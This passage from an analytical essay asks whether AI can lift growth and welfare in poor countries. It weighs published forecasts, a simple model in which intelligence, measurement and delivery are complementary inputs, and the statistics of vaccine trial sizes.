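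He also describes how poor countries could gain more than this suggests. If intelligence became cheap enough, people could apply it to problems that were never worth paying someone to solve, such as improving a small workshop's designs. AI that could complete whole jobs alone might help less educated workers most, since they could ask for a marketing plan without knowing how to write one. Poor countries may also allow uses that professional groups or regulators block elsewhere. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so an AI doctor would face less competition in Kenya and might be more useful there.

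Rethink Priorities is more concerned about politics and trade. It expects AI to work best on problems caused by missing information, such as a late drought warning or an undiagnosed illness. It argues that poor countries would catch up with rich ones only if three more conditions held: disease, climate and other geographic burdens were their main obstacle, AI did not make governments much worse, and manufacturing remained a path to growth or another path replaced it.

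More measurement could do harm if a government misused it. Rethink Priorities warns that AI could help authoritarian rulers combine existing records on citizens and examine individuals more closely. A detailed household register that could help a ministry find poor families could also help the police find government critics.

The analysis is pessimistic about growth, but this does not rule out large gains in welfare. The mobile payment service M-Pesa, for example, reduced poverty in East Africa and helped families keep eating through hard times, although the evidence that it raised productivity is much weaker. The analysis also excludes superintelligence, so it does not directly address Amodei's argument.

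Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. If AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials may still take years. They also ask how regulators could speed up testing, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulations. They say AI company leaders who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore such obstacles. This criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who discusses clinical trials at length and expects them to delay an effective drug by about a year. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI can help people change slow institutions.

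The earlier model can include these obstacles by adding delivery, D, which stands for staff, roads and payment systems. If all three inputs are complements with equal weight and ρ = −1, then

Y = 3/(1/I + 1/M + 1/D)

Suppose intelligence is unlimited and a country has a measurement level (M) of 1 but a delivery level (D) of only 0.1. Doubling measurement then raises the result by about 5%, while doubling delivery raises it by 83%. If M is 0.1 and D is 1, the two percentages swap. Both countries would see little benefit from a more intelligent AI, but the first would need to spend its money on delivery and the second on measurement.

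### How published forecasts treat data

Several forecasts of AI's economic impact include data in some form. The African Development Bank expects Africa's GDP to reach $4.23 trillion by 2035 on its current path. In *Africa’s AI Productivity Gain* (2025), the Bank projects $5.23 trillion, about 24% more, if countries use AI under the right conditions. Its announcement, *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), lists those conditions as data, computing power, skills, trust and capital. The Bank expects agriculture to receive 20% of the gain and health 7%.

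Comparing the two GDP figures cannot show how much of the extra $1 trillion depends on data, because all five conditions change together. The African Development Bank also wants data that are reliable and that different computer systems can exchange. A country could meet that standard with business and tax records and still not know which of its villages are hungry.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the world economy built for the International Monetary Fund. In the model, AI's effect on a country depends on how exposed its industries are to AI, how prepared the country is, and what access it has to data and technology. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Because the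 model groups data with technology, this result does not show what better data alone would achieve.

Other forecasts explain the gap between countries mainly by factors other than measurement. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, points to poor countries' small knowledge-intensive service sectors and shortages of digital infrastructure, skills and finance. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds larger short-run gains where infrastructure, regulation and skills are better. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models developing economies in which formal firms combine imported AI with workers and physical capital. Its results depend on how easily AI can replace workers, and the model does not include measurement as an input.

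Adding measurement to these forecasts could change which countries they predict will gain most. Suppose two countries differ only in measurement, with M = 2 in one and M = 1 in the other. If the inputs are complements (ρ = −1), the better-measured country does 33% better when I is 1 and 98% better when I is 100. If they are substitutes (ρ = ½), its lead shrinks from 46% to 8% over the same range. Cheap AI could therefore either widen the gap between countries with good and bad statistics or nearly close it.

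Missing measurement could also change the timing of AI's effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back the rest. In simulations of the American economy, Jones and Tonetti found that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would become explosive, but not until around 2060. Household visits could be a weak link in programmes that have to find the poorest families, though not in those that treat everyone alike.

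The total gain may change much less. GDP measures what an economy produces, and most production does not depend on knowing what each poor household eats. A GDP forecast that leaves out household surveys could therefore be nearly right but of little use for predicting whether hunger will fall.

### Medicines and vaccines from elsewhere

A new vaccine can save lives in a village that no survey interviewer has visited. Amodei is most optimistic about health partly because some inventions also make delivery easier. Malaria treatment has to be repeated with each infection, whereas health workers might need to give a vaccine only once. Scientists might also use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population as it breeds, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. That would take a few central decisions instead of millions of individual treatments. Better seeds could similarly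 spread through markets.

Drug developers may not work on the diseases of the poor without extra incentives. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. It expects AI drug discovery to favour profitable markets unless governments or donors fund other work.

Researchers also have to measure who falls ill during a trial. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so better drugs would need less testing. The standard formula for trial size supports this. Suppose 10% of unvaccinated children catch a disease during the trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a vaccine's benefit, researchers need about 3,200 children in each group if it prevents 20% of cases, but only about 100 if it prevents 90%. They would still need a larger trial to look for rare side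 effects.

The trial also has to take place where the disease is common. If only 1% of unvaccinated children caught it, the trial would need ten times as many children, about 1,050 in each group, to detect the benefit of the vaccine that prevents 90% of cases. Researchers therefore need some local measurement of the disease before they choose a site. A vaccine may also work less well where children are malnourished or a different strain is circulating, so a successful trial in one country may not be enough evidence for another.

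Once a vaccine works, a health ministry can offer it to every child without knowing which families are poor. Local data matter more if doses are scarce or the disease is nearly gone. Amodei notes that polio and guinea worm are down to fewer than 100 cases a year. Health workers have to find those last cases, often in remote or dangerous places, and keep searching even after the count reaches zero.
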